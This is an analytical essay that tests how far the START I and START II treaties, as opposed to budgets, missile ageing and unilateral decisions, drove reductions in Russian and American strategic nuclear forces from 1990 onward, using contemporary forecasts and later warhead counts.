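Forecasts based on much the same facts differed widely. In *The Evolution of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Force*, the Stanford physicist Dean Wilkening (1998) expected most of the existing force to become obsolete soon after 2000 and thought Russia would have to modernise to keep nuclear parity with the United States. He estimated that Russia could probably keep slightly more than 4,000 warheads over the next two decades under START I, and expected between 1,800 and 2,500 under START II, which banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. He cautioned that uncertain funding made an accurate estimate impossible.

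Podvig estimated, type by type, that Russia's force would have 4,031 warheads in January 2008 under START I. He assumed that the SS-18s would last 20 years, the SS-19s 25 and the SS-25s 15, and that Russia would build ten Topol-Ms a year.

Hoffman's figures in the Washington Post, drawn from interviews with Russian and Western experts, were 1,200 warheads for 2007 and 700 for 2012. The experts expected this decline with or without further treaties. They thought the bombers would probably become obsolete and the land-based missiles would reach the end of their lives within a decade. An American naval analyst predicted that the missile submarines would be "virtually extinct" by then. Lev Volkov, a Russian strategist, expected only 700 warheads in ten years even if the economy grew strongly.

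Much of the gap between 4,031 and 1,200 depends on how long missiles last. In Podvig's forecast, 128 SS-18s and 130 SS-19s carry 2,060 warheads, just over half the total, and nearly all of these missiles would have been past their original service lives by 2008. Removing them leaves 1,971 warheads, and removing the bombers' 800 cruise missiles as well leaves 1,171. That is close to the newspaper's figure, although its experts may have calculated theirs differently.

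The lowest forecasts were far too low. The Post had given a figure of 700 warheads for 2012, but ten years later, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads. The real gap was wider, because that total counts each bomber as one warhead. The treaties are unlikely to explain the gap, since none of them required Russia to keep a missile it wanted to retire.

Podvig overestimated both how quickly Russia would retire old missiles and how many new ones it would build. On his assumptions, Russia would have had 216 SS-25s at the start of 2003 and 45 at the start of 2008, but it still had 312 in January 2004. He also expected 50 Topol-Ms by the start of 2003, but Russia had only 36 a year later.

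### How Russia kept old missiles in service

In Interfax's *Extending missile service life ensures sufficient strength of Strategic Missile Forces*, General Vitaly Linnik, the missile force's deputy commander for armament, described how Russia extends its missiles' service lives. Crews launch a few missiles near their age limit. Engineers check others for flaws and run them on test benches, send components back to the factories for more tests, and inspect the equipment at the bases. The commanders and the chief designers then agree on a new limit. A successful flight by one of the oldest missiles gives some confidence in younger ones of the same design. In 1995 and 1996, Russia fired SS-19s that had stood in silos for more than 20 years and used the results to raise the type's permitted life to 21 years.

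The checks can be fairly simple. Cranny-Evans reports in *Russia to extend service life of UR-100N 'Stiletto' ICBM to 2023* that the SS-19's makers guaranteed it for ten years, then repeatedly extended the guarantee by examining the fuel tanks, the propellant's condition and the strength of the load-bearing structure. A military can also keep missiles longer by accepting that fewer of them will work. If 95 of every 100 missiles would launch when new and 85 would after 25 years, the older force would still be formidable.

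Linnik said the research cost about as much as one or two new missiles and would let Russia keep dozens of old ones. He said service lives had reached two to three times their original length. Linnik spoke for the service that ran the programme, and others were less confident. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed the missile force's research institute, told Hoffman that the work was expensive and labour-intensive, and that repairs would eventually cost more than new missiles. Volkov thought that after 22 or 23 years "everything starts to collapse or fall apart". Fedorov complained in 2005 that neither supporters nor opponents had published data that would let an outsider judge.

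The record since then favours Linnik on how long missiles can last, though it says less about the cost.

| Missile | Fuel | Built in | Original life | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18, last version | Liquid | Ukraine | 15 years | Officially extended to between 27 and 30 years; about 40 may remain |
| SS-19 | Liquid | Russia | 10 years | Officially extended to 36 years; a few now carry a new glide vehicle |
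| SS-24 | Solid | Ukraine | 10 years | No long extension; last launcher eliminated in 2007 |
| SS-25 | Solid | Russia | 10–15 years | Officially extended to 26 years; the last left service in 2023 |

Russia depended on Ukraine to keep the SS-18 in service. In 2006 the two countries agreed that Ukrainian specialists would help, and after a test flight in December 2009 Russia raised the service-life limit for the last version from 20 years to 23. Commanders began to talk of 33 years. The co-operation ended after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and the official figure came down. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 40 of the missiles remain, but the last known test flight was in 2013, and without newer tests outsiders cannot tell how many would work. The replacement, the Sarmat, was due in 2018, but by March 2026 the same researchers could find no sign that Russia had put one on duty.

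The SS-19s that carry the glide vehicle are thought to come from a batch of about 30 missiles that Russia obtained from Ukraine. They had never been fuelled, so they were in much better condition than expected for their age.

### What ten more years of service do to a forecast

Suppose a country has 360 missiles, built in ten yearly batches of 36 and now aged 5 to 14 years. It builds ten new ones a year. Every missile retires when it reaches its age limit, which is either 15 or 25 years.

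| Years from now | Force with a 15-year life | Force with a 25-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 360 |
| 5 | 230 | 410 |
| 10 | 100 | 460 |
| 15 | 150 | 330 |
| 20 | 150 | 200 |

After ten years, the old missiles are 15 to 24 years old. With the shorter service life, all 360 have been retired and only the 100 new ones remain. With the longer service life, all 360 are still in service and the force has grown to 460. To keep 360 missiles without extending their lives, the country would have to build 36 a year instead of ten.

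A treaty might set a ceiling of 300 missiles in year ten. If missiles last 15 years, the slack is 300 − 100, or 200, and the treaty requires no cut. If they last 25 years, with the same factories and starting force, the treaty requires a cut of 160.

By year 20 the advantage has shrunk to 50 missiles, because the whole original force has retired even with the longer life. A force that gets P new missiles a year, each lasting L years, eventually settles at P × L, which is 150 with the shorter life and 250 with the longer one. Life extension gave Russia time, but it still had to build new missiles.

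### Why the lowest forecasts failed

Economic recovery seems to be only part of the explanation. The economy grew by about 7 percent a year from 2000, helped by oil and gas exports, and Cooper's index of military output rose from 14 in 1997 to 43 in 2005. But the Post's figures already allowed for some recovery and would have been lower still without it, according to the caption to its chart. The recovery also did little for missile production, since Russia was adding only six or seven Topol-Ms a year in the mid-2000s.

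Part of the reason is that the missile's price had risen 250 percent since 2000, according to figures Cooper cites. Arms factories were charging the state for the upkeep of idle workshops, and spending on weapons grew much faster than the number of weapons. So the recovery probably did more to maintain old weapons than to build new ones. Russia resumed producing the missile for its seven newest submarines, which kept those submarines useful after the Typhoons had gone.

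Some of the pessimists' other assumptions proved wrong within a couple of years. Hoffman reported that Russia had only six Blackjack bombers and that talks to buy back 19 more stranded in Ukraine had produced no deal. In 1999 Ukraine agreed to hand over eight of the 19, along with three older bombers and several hundred cruise missiles. Russia also finished building another Blackjack that had stood incomplete in a factory, which brought its fleet to 15.

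The biggest mistake was to attribute the retirement of multiple-warhead missiles to ageing alone, when it was partly a policy. In 2001 Podvig forecast that Russia would have no more than 1,100 warheads by 2010. He thought a new treaty was very unlikely to change this much, because Russia was planning to make the reductions anyway. But his forecast is a poor estimate of what would have happened without a treaty, because it followed a 1998 government plan that was written to comply with START II and so assumed that the SS-18s and SS-19s would be retired.

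Podvig had noted that an American missile-defence system might lead Russia to keep more weapons. In 2000, after a long dispute in which the General Staff wanted to shift money from nuclear to conventional forces, the Russian government set a goal of 1,500 warheads by 2010. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the two countries signed the Moscow Treaty, which did not ban multiple warheads. Later that year Russia raised its goal to between 1,700 and 2,200. It decided to extend the permitted lives of its land-based missiles to 25 or 27 years, and perhaps 30, to keep every missile until the end of that period, and to pay for this partly by buying fewer Topol-Ms. Fedorov writes that until then officials had assumed such extensions were impossible or very risky.

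### How much of the decline was forced

Russia had little choice about new production in the 1990s. It could not have kept 10,000 warheads in service for long, because it was short of money, some of its most important factories were abroad, and its submarines were missing their overhauls. The Typhoons' missiles and the SS-24s would have been hard to keep on any budget Russia was likely to have.

After 2000, spending decisions mattered more. Cooper writes that the finance ministry, with successive presidents' support, held defence spending down, and that the government would not risk economic growth by giving the military a larger share of national income. With more money, Russia would have built more missiles, though perhaps not many more at first, because the industry's machinery was worn out and its workers were 54 years old on average. Extending the life of existing missiles was much less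 constrained. If Linnik's figure is even roughly right, Russia could afford to do this for Russian-built missiles, and the decision to retire or keep them was largely political.

A reasonable estimate is that Russia would have had between about 1,100 and 4,000 warheads in 2008 without a treaty. The lower figure assumes it retired its old multiple-warhead missiles, and the upper figure assumes it kept as many as it could. The upper figure is somewhat too high, because Podvig's total of 4,031 includes nearly 700 warheads on Typhoons and new submarines that had no usable missiles by then. But the true figure would probably have been in the upper half of the range, because extending the missiles' lives proved feasible, and in January 2004 Russia's land-based missiles alone were still counted as carrying 2,622 warheads.

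## Checking the estimate against START I and the failure of START II

START I set limits for the Soviet Union while it was still building missiles, but a much poorer Russia had to carry them out. Russia had until December 2001 to reduce its arsenal to 6,000 warheads. It had little reason to finish early if the treaty was causing the cuts, but the deadline should hardly have mattered if Russia was losing weapons because it could not maintain them.

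### How early the cuts came

According to figures Hoffman published in 1998, Russia had almost reached START I's limit of 6,000 strategic warheads four years before the deadline. The Soviet Union had 10,779 strategic warheads in 1990, and Russia had 6,260 in 1997. The arsenal had therefore shrunk by 4,519 warheads, or 95 percent of the 4,779 it had to lose to reach the limit. The figures came from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that also tracked nuclear arsenals.

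Other counts from about the same time differ. Norris and Cochran of the NRDC estimated in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) that about 7,250 warheads remained at the end of 1996. The governments' declarations for January 1997, published in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1997), list 6,758 in Russia and another 1,226 in Ukraine.

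| Count | Warheads in 1990 | Warheads in 1996–97 | Share of the fall to 6,000 completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRDC figures in the Washington Post | 10,779 | 6,260 | 95% |
| Norris and Cochran | 11,252 | about 7,250 | 76% |
| Official count, Russia only | 10,271 | 6,758 | 82% |
| Official count, Russia and Ukraine | 10,271 | 7,984 | 54% |

The official count is high partly because START I counted empty launchers as loaded. Every nuclear warhead had left Ukraine by January 1997, but the missiles and bombers there still counted as carrying 1,226. According to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, Russia had also retired 16 submarines and taken out their missiles, but the submarines still counted because nobody had finished removing their launch tubes.

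Other rules lowered the official count. Russia's 79 bombers counted as 562 warheads but could carry 800. Norris and Cochran did not use the treaty's figures for bombers, but they assumed every missile carried a full load, even though they thought this unlikely.

START's own rules determined how warheads counted towards the limit of 6,000, so strictly only the last row measures progress towards it. The 95 percent figure is based on a different kind of warhead count, but it is still informative because that count is closer to the number of weapons Russia could have fired. Together, the counts suggest that Russia took most of the weapons out of service early and destroyed the launchers later.

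Launchers also fell ahead of schedule. The four former Soviet states had cut theirs from 2,500 to 1,760 by 1996, 82 percent of the required reduction, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. That was already below both of the treaty's interim ceilings, so the interim deadlines did not determine the pace of the cuts. But a government may also start early because it knows a limit is coming. The types of weapons cut can help separate the two explanations.

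### What START I still required

Many of the weapons removed were old. Three types of land-based missile, which carried 554 warheads in 1990, were gone by January 1997. The treaty would also have pushed Russia to retire the 35 oldest of its 62 missile submarines, but most of those would have reached the end of their service lives by 2000. Russia had only 720 warheads on mobile land-based missiles, well below the START I limit of 1,100.

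The SS-18, however, fell under START I's separate limit of 154 heavy missiles, half of the 308 SS-18s that the Soviet Union had in 1990. Those 308 missiles carried 3,080 warheads, nearly a third of the Soviet total.

The breakup of the Soviet Union accounted for most of the halving. Norris and Cochran place 104 of the missiles in Kazakhstan and 204 in Russia. Once the missiles in Kazakhstan were gone, Russia had to remove 50 more, and it did so slowly. It had 186 in January 1997 and 166 in July 2001, still 12 over the limit five months before the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

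Russia might well have kept some of those 50 missiles without the treaty, because it kept other old SS-18s past their extended service life. The older SS-18s had entered service between 1979 and 1983, and their extended life of 15 years ran out by late 1998. Podvig cites reports that only 58 of the newest version were in Russian silos in 1999, which would mean that around 100 of the 166 missiles in 2001 were older ones.

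The limit therefore required Russia to cut up to 50 missiles, or 500 warheads, in 2001. But by January 2009 Russia had 68 SS-18s, far below the ceiling, so START I at most brought some retirements forward by a few years.

The overall warhead count also came close to its limit. In July 2001 Russia and Ukraine together had 5,988 warheads as counted under START I's rules, 12 below the limit. Their 1,211 launchers were almost 400 below the launcher limit. They still had 5,362 warheads on missiles, above the separate limit of 4,900.

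Much of this excess came from submarines that Russia had already stopped using but still had to dismantle to meet the limit. Five Typhoon submarines still counted as carrying a total of 1,000 warheads, although Russia had taken three of its six Typhoons out of service by late 1999. At least two of the five were therefore already retired, and those two accounted for 400 warheads.

START I may have mattered more outside Russia. The protocol that added Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to the treaty also committed them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. Hoffman wrote that Russia had made most of its START I cuts by eliminating missiles inherited from these three countries. The missiles in Ukraine and Kazakhstan alone accounted for the 2,280 warheads mentioned earlier.

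Even without START I, Russia and the United States would probably have pressed for the removal of these weapons, and another agreement might have achieved it. But START I already existed, with rules for destroying missiles that all five governments could adopt. It may have caused the removal of anywhere from none to most of the 2,280 warheads, and calculations based on the missiles' ages cannot narrow that range.

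### Why START II is a partial experiment

START II is closer to a test because it never took effect. Russia's actions after renouncing it in 2002 give some idea of what the treaty would have prevented.

START II is only a partial experiment because Russia spent much of the 1990s planning as if the treaty would enter into force. The arms-control researcher Nikolai Sokov pointed out in *Modernization Of Strategic Nuclear Weapons In Russia* (1998) that the only land-based missile Russia was developing had a single warhead, as START II required. He thought that without the treaty, political pressure to develop a new multiple-warhead missile made entirely in Russia might have been too strong to resist. START II would have left Russia with hardly any missiles in silos except 105 old SS-19s, so designers finished the silo version of the Topol-M before the mobile one.

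Sokov also gave a reason to doubt how much of this the treaty caused. The Soviet military had begun to prefer mobile missiles with fewer warheads before the country collapsed, and had cut the warheads on one submarine missile from seven to four. The long-range missiles it was planning in 1990 would have carried no more than five. On this view, START II sped up a change that the generals already wanted. But Sokov also wrote that Russia accepted a complete ban on multiple-warhead land missiles partly because it badly needed American help in getting nuclear weapons out of Ukraine.

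### The argument in Moscow

President Boris Yeltsin sent START II to the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, in 1995, but it did not approve the treaty until 14 April 2000. Some of the delay had little to do with missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) recounts. Deputies resented Yeltsin for forcing an unwanted prime minister on them in 1998. Fewer than 50 of them turned up when the defence and foreign ministers came to discuss the treaty that June. The Duma put off the treaty after American and British air strikes on Iraq in December 1998, and again when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

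Yeltsin's ministers argued that Russia could not afford to keep its forces at START I levels. They said its arsenal would shrink whether or not the Duma approved START II, but only the treaty would make the United States cut its forces too. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, said that without the treaty the United States would keep more than 8,000 warheads and "we will become a second-rate nuclear power". A 1997 protocol had moved the treaty's deadline for reductions from 2003 to the end of 2007. Officials said the missiles that the treaty banned would have reached the end of their service lives by then, so eliminating them would cost nothing extra.

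The Russian government believed that its forces would fall below START II's ceiling even without the treaty. It wanted the treaty to impose a binding ceiling on the United States.

The treaty's critics accepted that Russia was short of money but drew a different conclusion. The missiles that START II banned were the core of the Russian force, and putting ten warheads on one missile was a cheap way to keep a large arsenal. Critics expected Russia to fall to about 1,500 warheads without them. Lev Rokhlin, then chairman of the Duma's defence committee, calculated that Russia would need 500 to 700 extra single-warhead missiles to reach the treaty's limit, which would cost $40 billion to $50 billion including silos and other infrastructure. Russia was then struggling to build ten missiles a year.

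They also thought the rules for removing warheads favoured the United States. START II let each side take up to four warheads off most missiles. An American missile with three warheads could drop to one and stay in its silo. A Russian missile with ten could drop only to six, which the treaty still banned, so Russia would have to eliminate it. The treaty made an exception for 105 SS-19s, which could go from six warheads to one. It also still allowed several warheads on submarine missiles, which made up most of the American force.

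By one Russian estimate, the United States could store 2,000 of the warheads it removed and put them back if the treaty collapsed. This concern had some basis, since Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000) reported in *START II Nears Ratification, Implementation Still at Risk* that the United States planned to keep 2,500 warheads as a "hedge" in case Russia became hostile again.

Some supporters agreed that START II was unfair but hoped a third treaty would correct this. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had outlined one at Helsinki in 1997, with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. Critics replied that once START II was in force, the Americans would have little reason to negotiate. Two Russian officials proposed in 1998 that Russia give up on these talks and keep an independent force of 1,000 warheads.

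The main dispute was over what Russia would do without START II. Opponents wanted to keep the SS-18s longer, put three warheads on the new Topol-M, and eventually build another large missile. Many of the treaty's supporters thought Russia couldn't afford this. Dvorkin, the head of the missile force's research institute, told Hoffman that a return to multiple warheads would be "impossible from the economic point of view".

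The critics also worried about missile defence. A system that could stop a small attack would matter more as Russia's arsenal shrank, and multiple-warhead missiles are a cheap way to overwhelm such a system. The Duma's law therefore let Russia withdraw from START II if the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Russia also required American approval of the related agreements, and Cirincione and Wolfsthal correctly predicted that this condition would make START II hard to bring into force.

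### Podvig's two forecasts

In October 1999, while the Duma was still delaying ratification, Podvig forecast in *Russian Nuclear Forces in Ten Years with and without START II* that Russia would have about 1,300 warheads in 2008 if the treaty took effect and about 3,000 if it did not.

The lower forecast was 300 single-warhead Topol-M missiles, seven Delta IV submarines, and about 80 bombers. Podvig expected the Typhoons to be gone and the next submarine class to be barely ready. With that force, Russia would have trouble deploying even the 2,000 warheads proposed for START III, let alone the 3,000 to 3,500 allowed under START II.

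The higher forecast differed only in its land-based missiles, because START II's failure would not affect submarines or bombers. Most multiple-warhead missiles would reach the end of their service lives by 2005, but Podvig identified two groups that could last until at least 2010. These were at least 90 of the newest SS-18s, including some withdrawn from Kazakhstan, and about 30 SS-19s from Ukraine that had never been fuelled. Russia could also put three warheads on each Topol-M.

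The arithmetic works out if all 300 Topol-Ms carry three warheads:

- 90 SS-18s with ten warheads each add 900.
- 30 SS-19s with six each add 180.
- Two extra warheads on each of 300 Topol-Ms add 600.

That comes to 1,680, almost exactly the gap between the two forecasts. Podvig thought the higher path would require little short-term spending beyond what Russia already planned. Russia would need either a new multiple-warhead missile or more Topol-Ms to stay at 3,000 after the SS-18s wore out.

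### What Russia had at the end of 2008

Estimates of how many warheads Russia had around that time depend on the counting rule. Perfilyev gives 4,138 under START I's rules in July 2008, but also cites an estimate of 2,825 for January 2009, based on 634 missiles and bombers in service. The official START I figure is far above even Podvig's higher forecast, but it includes missiles and submarines that no longer worked.

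The Russian government sometimes blurred this difference. At a 2010 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it handed out a brochure that presented START totals as the "actual quantity of nuclear weapons". This made Russia's reductions look smaller than they were. As Kristensen pointed out in *Russian Nuclear Weapons Account Falls Short*, the brochure listed 3,900 strategic warheads when Russia had deployed only about 2,600.

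Podvig was forecasting usable weapons, so the January 2009 estimate is the right comparison. That estimate assigns 856 cruise missiles to 77 bombers, or about 11 each, while Podvig's totals allow only about seven each. To avoid this mismatch, the table leaves out bombers and counts the warheads that missiles in service could carry.

| Missiles | Forecast with START II | Forecast without START II | Russia in January 2009 |
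|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 0 | 900 | 680 |
| SS-19 | 0 | 180 | 432 |
| SS-25 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Topol-M | 300 | 900 | 65 |
| Submarine missiles | 448 | 448 | 612 |
| **Total** | **748** | **2,428** | **1,969** |

Russia ended up nearly three-quarters of the way from the lower forecast to the higher one. Podvig was partly right about the total, but he expected a different mix of forces. He expected 300 Topol-Ms with three warheads each, and Russia had 65 with one each. Russia made up for the missing warheads by keeping more than twice as many SS-19s as he expected, along with many SS-25s and some older submarines.

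His lower forecast therefore overstates what Russia would have had under START II, because it assumes 235 new missiles that Russia never built. A better comparison applies the treaty's rules to Russia's actual force in January 2009. Russia would have had to eliminate its 68 SS-18s, which would have removed 680 warheads. It could have kept its 72 SS-19s with one warhead each, which would have removed another 360. Together, these cuts would have reduced the warheads on land-based missiles by 1,040, from 1,357 to 317.

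Russia would probably have spent some of the savings on new missiles. In 2002 it decided to buy fewer Topol-Ms, partly to pay for keeping old missiles, and under START II it might have bought more. But even if it had somehow built all 300 Topol-Ms, it would still have had about 800 fewer warheads on land than it did. So the ban on multiple warheads would have reduced Russia's force by roughly 800 to 1,040 warheads at that date.

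The treaty's overall ceiling of 3,500 warheads would have had much less effect. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimated that Russia had 3,113 strategic warheads in January 2008, just after START II's extended deadline. Yeltsin's ministers correctly predicted that Russia would fall below the ceiling without being forced to, but they wrongly expected all the banned missiles to have worn out by then. The treaty's critics in the Duma were right that Russia could keep many of them.

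The difference outlasted the old missiles because Russia built new ones with several warheads. *Russian nuclear forces, 2020* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020) lists 46 SS-18s still in service and 140 launchers for the Yars, a successor to the Topol-M that carries about four warheads. These two types could carry 1,020 of the 1,136 warheads on Russia's land-based missiles. START II would have banned deploying either type with more than one warhead.

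### The economy and missile defence

Russia's economic recovery during the same years probably wasn't the main reason the missiles stayed. Podvig already thought Russia could afford to keep them when he wrote his forecast, a year after the 1998 default. Sokov thought the government would have found the money for strategic weapons even in the hard years of the 1990s if it had felt threatened.

Other treaties had little effect on the comparison. START I was still in force, but its limit of 154 heavy missiles was more than twice the number Russia had. Russia was already below the Moscow Treaty's limit by its own count, which left out bomber weapons.

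The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is much harder to separate from START II's failure. It gave Russia a reason to keep missiles that could overwhelm a defence, and led Russia to renounce START II, which would have banned them. Podvig had expected both in 1999, when he wrote that Russia seemed ready to follow START II's terms, even without ratification, as long as the United States kept to the ABM Treaty. He had "no doubt" that Russia would put more warheads on its new missiles if the Americans left.

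If the ABM Treaty had survived, Russia might therefore have retired most of its multiple-warhead missiles even without START II in force. If START II had been in force when the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia could have used its right to withdraw and kept the missiles. The extra 800 to 1,040 warheads are best understood as the result of losing both treaties, and Russia's record alone does not show how many resulted from each loss.

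## Checking American cuts against budgets and existing plans

Russia cut its forces partly because it could not pay for them, but the United States could afford to keep its own. In 1998 American nuclear forces and their support cost about $20 billion a year. June O'Neill, director of the Congressional Budget Office, calculated in *Estimated Budgetary Impacts of Alternative Levels of Strategic Forces* (1998) that staying at START I levels rather than cutting to START II levels would add about $700 million a year. The ages of its missiles are therefore a poor guide to what the United States would have kept without treaties. Its published plans are a better guide, although a treaty under negotiation may already have influenced them.

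### When the warheads went

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists the total number of American warheads on 30 September, the end of each fiscal year. There were 21,392 in 1990 and 10,979 in 1994, two months before START I entered into force. By 2023 there were 3,748. So 59 percent of the reduction between 1990 and 2023 came before the treaty took effect.

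| Period | Fall in the stockpile | Share of the fall since 1990 | Treaty at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 10,413 | 59% | START I signed but not in force |
| 1994–2001 | 453 | 3% | START I in force |
| 2001–2010 | 5,460 | 31% | Moscow Treaty in force from 2003 |
| 2010–2023 | 1,318 | 7% | New START in force from 2011 |

In the seven years when START I's reductions were falling due, the stockpile shrank by only 4 percent.

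These totals include stored warheads and tactical weapons (shorter-range bombs, shells and missiles meant for use on a battlefield or at sea), so they do not measure what the treaties limited. A warhead leaves the total when the military retires it, which can be years before anyone dismantles it. In fiscal 2007 the stockpile fell by 2,144 warheads, but the department dismantled only 545. START I could have forced launchers out of service without changing the total if the military had put the launchers' warheads in storage.

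NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* estimates that strategic warheads fell from 13,395 in 1990 to 8,801 in 1994, and other warheads from 7,816 to 2,211. About 55 percent of the reduction was therefore in weapons that START I did not cover. The estimates for single years are less reliable than those for the whole period. They show tactical warheads increasing by more than 1,300 in 1991, probably because the NRDC changed how it classified some warheads.

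### The cuts of 1991 that no treaty required

On 27 September 1991, eight weeks after signing START I, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush acted without an agreement and invited Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. The American stockpile shrank by 5,300 warheads over the following year, the largest fall in the period.

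The initiative went further than the START I negotiators had managed. They had left long-range nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines out of the treaty, and each government had instead made a separate political promise to deploy no more than 880 of them and to declare its planned number every year. An official *Article-by-Article Analysis* of START I explains that the American declaration would be zero once the navy had carried out Bush's order.

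Tactical weapons are a rough comparison group because none of the strategic arms treaties limited them. They fell by 72 percent between 1990 and 1994, according to the NRDC's figures, while strategic warheads fell by 34 percent. Tactical weapons fell by more than 90 percent between September 1991 and 2023, according to the Department of Energy.

The comparison shows that the United States could make very deep cuts without a treaty and not reverse them. It is weaker evidence about strategic forces, because strategic missiles still had most of their old targets. Many tactical weapons were meant to stop a Soviet army from advancing through Germany, and by late 1991 that army was withdrawing. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, the US government also wanted the Soviet Union to gather up its own scattered tactical weapons quickly.

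The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, which compares the 1991 initiatives with the START treaties, finds that unilateral cuts can be faster and more sweeping than negotiated ones. But neither side gets agreed inspections, and either can change its mind.

### What START I required of the United States

Two days before Bush's announcement, Reischauer (1991), O'Neill's predecessor at the Congressional Budget Office, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee what START I would change. His testimony previewed *The START Treaty and Beyond* (1991), a study the office published the next month. The testimony compared the forces of early 1991 with those the administration already planned, and then with those planned forces adjusted to comply with the treaty.

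| American strategic forces | Warheads | Launchers and bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1991 | 12,850 | 1,885 |
| Existing plan, without START I | 11,534 | 1,749 |
| Existing plan, adjusted for START I | 10,455 | 1,600 |

The treaty would remove 2,395 warheads from the forces of early 1991, but 1,079 warheads and 149 launchers from the forces in the plan. The cut from the planned forces could come entirely from the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads. In the office's example, the United States would retire 149 of these missiles and take two warheads off each of another 316.

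The plan already called for retiring the oldest weapons (22 submarines, 450 Minuteman II missiles and 77 B-52G bombers), which together carried 4,510 warheads. New weapons would replace about 3,200 of these warheads, so the total would fall by only 1,316. The new weapons included 75 B-2 stealth bombers, 500 small single-warhead missiles, and enough Trident submarines, each with 24 missile tubes, to bring that fleet to 18.

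START I also seemed likely to save little money. Reischauer expected it to save at most a few hundred million dollars a year, out of about $50 billion for nuclear forces, and nothing in its first years because inspections would cost money.

The answer changes if the cuts are measured against an older plan. In January 1990 the administration wanted 132 B-2s and at least 23 Tridents, and planned to put its 50 Peacekeeper missiles on railway cars. Compared with that plan, complying with START I would save nearly $7 billion a year. Adding the extra bombers and submarines back to the later plan gives a force of about 13,500 warheads, from which the treaty would require a cut of about 3,000.

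Reischauer thought that progress in the START talks might have allowed the administration to shrink its plan early, but that budget pressure could also explain some of the change. The Congressional Budget Office was then predicting a federal deficit of $362 billion for 1992. The Warsaw Pact had also dissolved between the two plans. Nobody has a good way of dividing the $7 billion among these causes, but the January 1990 plan is probably the worse baseline, because the administration wrote it to meet a Soviet threat that had shrunk a great deal by the time START I was signed.

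Bush cut the later plan too. In January 1992 he cancelled the small missile and stopped B-2 production at 20 aircraft, though the fleet eventually reached 21. These cancellations removed 1,472 warheads from the planned force, more than the 1,079 that START I would have removed.

But START I counted a B-2 as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, so cancelling 54 of them did little to help the United States comply. The later plan came to 7,078 warheads under the treaty's counting rules and 6,524 after the cancellations, still over the limit of 6,000. The missiles alone counted for 5,456 warheads, against their separate limit of 4,900. The launcher total had dropped to 1,195, about 400 below the ceiling.

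On this estimate, START I no longer required the United States to give up any launchers, but it did require it to take about 560 warheads off its missiles. That cut was small compared with the thousands of warheads that left the force in those years, and the United States could have reversed it by putting the warheads back.

The treaty might have had a larger indirect effect if it made the cancellations easier. Bush paired them with an offer of further cuts if Moscow would give up its multiple-warhead land-based missiles, and this offer led to START II. According to the Nuclear Information Project's *Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the military was still adjusting to the unilateral cuts of September 1991 and January 1992 when the two presidents agreed on START II's outline in June 1992. Air Force Magazine's *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* (1992) put the planned force under START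 I at 8,556 warheads in 1998. In 1991 the Congressional Budget Office had expected 10,455 under the same treaty, so American plans had fallen by about 1,900 warheads while the treaty's ceiling stayed the same.

### The law against cutting early

In the late 1990s the START treaties may have kept some American weapons in service. In its defence act for fiscal 1998, the U.S. Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to retire strategic forces, or even to prepare to retire them, below four levels:

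- 71 B-52H bombers
- 18 Trident submarines
- 500 Minuteman III missiles
- 50 Peacekeeper missiles

The Secretary of Defense could waive the ban only if START II entered into force. In January 1999, a reporter asked the Pentagon's spokesman whether it would cut its forces without waiting for Russia. He replied that the law prevented this and that "we will continue to follow the law" (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 1999).

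The navy wanted to retire its four oldest Tridents. Admiral Jay Johnson, its most senior officer, told Congress that he could ensure national security without them, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an advocacy group that opposed the ban. General Eugene Habiger, a former commander of American nuclear forces, saw no military need to stay at START I levels.

O'Neill estimated where the $700 million a year would have gone. The four submarines carried an older missile, so keeping them in the long run would have meant buying about 100 new missiles at $40 million each, or about $400 million a year. Modifying the submarines to carry the new missiles would have cost another $100 million a year, and overhauling them, including refuelling their reactors, $70 million. The remaining $130 million would have paid for operating the submarines and the Peacekeepers.

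In April 1999, an assistant secretary of defense went before a Senate subcommittee to defend the force the administration wanted if Russia did not ratify START II (Warner 1999). Officials testified that month that cutting the fleet from 18 Trident submarines to 14 would save $5 billion to $6 billion by 2005, and that the remaining force could still survive an attack. This testimony is useful evidence of what the administration would have chosen with START I in force and START II out of reach.

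Senator Bob Kerrey tried to remove the ban that May. The Arms Control Association's *Kerrey Amendment on Nuclear Reductions Defeated* reports that he feared the ban was forcing Russia to keep a larger arsenal than it could control. Senator Bob Smith and others replied that the ban kept pressure on the Duma to ratify START II. The Senate rejected the amendment 56 to 44, even though the Clinton administration also wanted the ban repealed.

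Smith's argument had some merit. Supporters of START II in Moscow were telling the Duma that the United States would keep a much larger force if the treaty failed, and the American ban made that threat believable. The Duma approved START II in April 2000, though with the conditions that kept it from taking effect. Kerrey's fear is harder to support, because Russia's budget and the condition of its missiles limited its forces far more than anything Congress did.

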